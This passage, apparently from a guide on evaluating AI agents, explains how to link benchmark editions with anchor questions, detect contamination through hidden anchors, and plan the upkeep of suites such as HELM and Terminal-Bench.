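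If the anchors averaged 0.2 on the old scale and −0.1 on the new one, the team adds 0.3 to every value on the new scale. The team can then predict how a new version would have scored on the old edition without running the retired questions.

Linking fails if the anchors have changed, and a leak is the most dangerous case. Suppose a new model would really pass 65% of the anchors, a drop of 6 points, but has memorised the answers to one in six of those it would otherwise fail. Its score on the anchors stays at 71%, and it does worse on the new questions. This is the same pattern that seemed reassuring before, so the team concludes that the new questions are harder, when in fact the model has got worse.

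*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book of practices for teams that build such agents, recommends treating contamination as a property of a model-benchmark pair. Anchors that were uncontaminated for last year's model may not be for this year's. The book also recommends pairing every public benchmark score with a matched private test and measuring the gap between the two scores. A team could do the same with its anchors by hiding some from developers and from any system that logs data for training. If scores on the visible anchors hold steady while scores on the hidden ones fall, the visible ones have probably leaked or developers have tuned the product to them.

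Other failures are less dramatic:

- The anchors may be too easy. If both versions pass nearly all of them, a steady score says little about harder requests.
- They may cover only old features. If the new questions concern a database that the agent started to use last month, its results on older databases can't show how hard those questions are.
- Their correct answers may have changed. The team can correct the key and re-score the saved answers from both versions, but if the old answers are lost, it should drop the item as an anchor.
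- They may have changed in difficulty relative to each other. An anchor that has suddenly become much easier than the rest deserves a closer look, although this check would miss a leak that affected all of them equally.

Errors also build up over a series of editions. In the example, the standard error of the change on anchors is 1.7 points. If a team refreshed its suite monthly and added up twelve such changes, with independent errors, the standard error after a year would be about 6 points, too large to tell a modest improvement from none. Keeping some anchors for the whole year avoids this, because the team can compare the first and last versions directly. But the longer an item stays in use, the more likely it is to leak or go out of date.

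### Upkeep as part of the design

All of this takes continuing work, and even a well-known suite can run short of people to do it. HELM, designed as a living benchmark, entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under its policy, volunteers maintain it as time allows, and the code and leaderboards stay available, but the leaderboards get no new evaluations. The maintainers still accept fixes for serious bugs. They also accept scenarios and models that are widely used, published in a peer-reviewed venue or of significant interest to a particular community, but not new features or "homebrew" scenarios.

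The leaderboards have therefore stopped updating, but the suite behind them can still grow a little. A company that wants to compare a model from late 2026 with HELM's published results has to run the evaluation itself and recreate the original conditions as closely as it can.

HELM could also stop working even if its items don't change. Many of its scenarios and models rely on outside APIs, which may change in ways that break the software, and providers may retire the models. The policy warns of this and advises users to test their scenarios and models before relying on them. In a release gate, a suite that crashes does less harm than one that keeps running but parses a new reply format incorrectly, because the team may mistake the resulting lower score for a regression. Re-scoring a few saved replies with known results before each run would catch scoring errors, and sending one live request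 with a known answer would catch many connection errors.

HELM's licence lets a company keep and modify its own copy. Doing so protects the company from unwanted changes but makes it responsible for every later repair.

Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, is maintained more actively. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of version 2.0 that led to revised tasks in version 2.1. The project published the revisions, the discussion behind them, and the change in each task's pass rate, so users can see which tasks account for a difference in total score between the two versions. The maintainers have since made the audit part of their regular task review. Because that process keeps changing, they also saved a copy of the workflow, prompts and results from the time of the paper.

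A company can plan for this work when it first builds a suite by naming an owner and setting aside time for each new edition. The analytics agent's team, for example, might plan to replace 52 questions, a tenth of the suite, every three months. Checking the new questions at 24 minutes each would take about 21 hours. Before switching, the team would run the current agent on both editions, which adds one three-hour run if the team already has a recent result on the old edition. After a year, at least 311 of the original 519 questions would remain as anchors.
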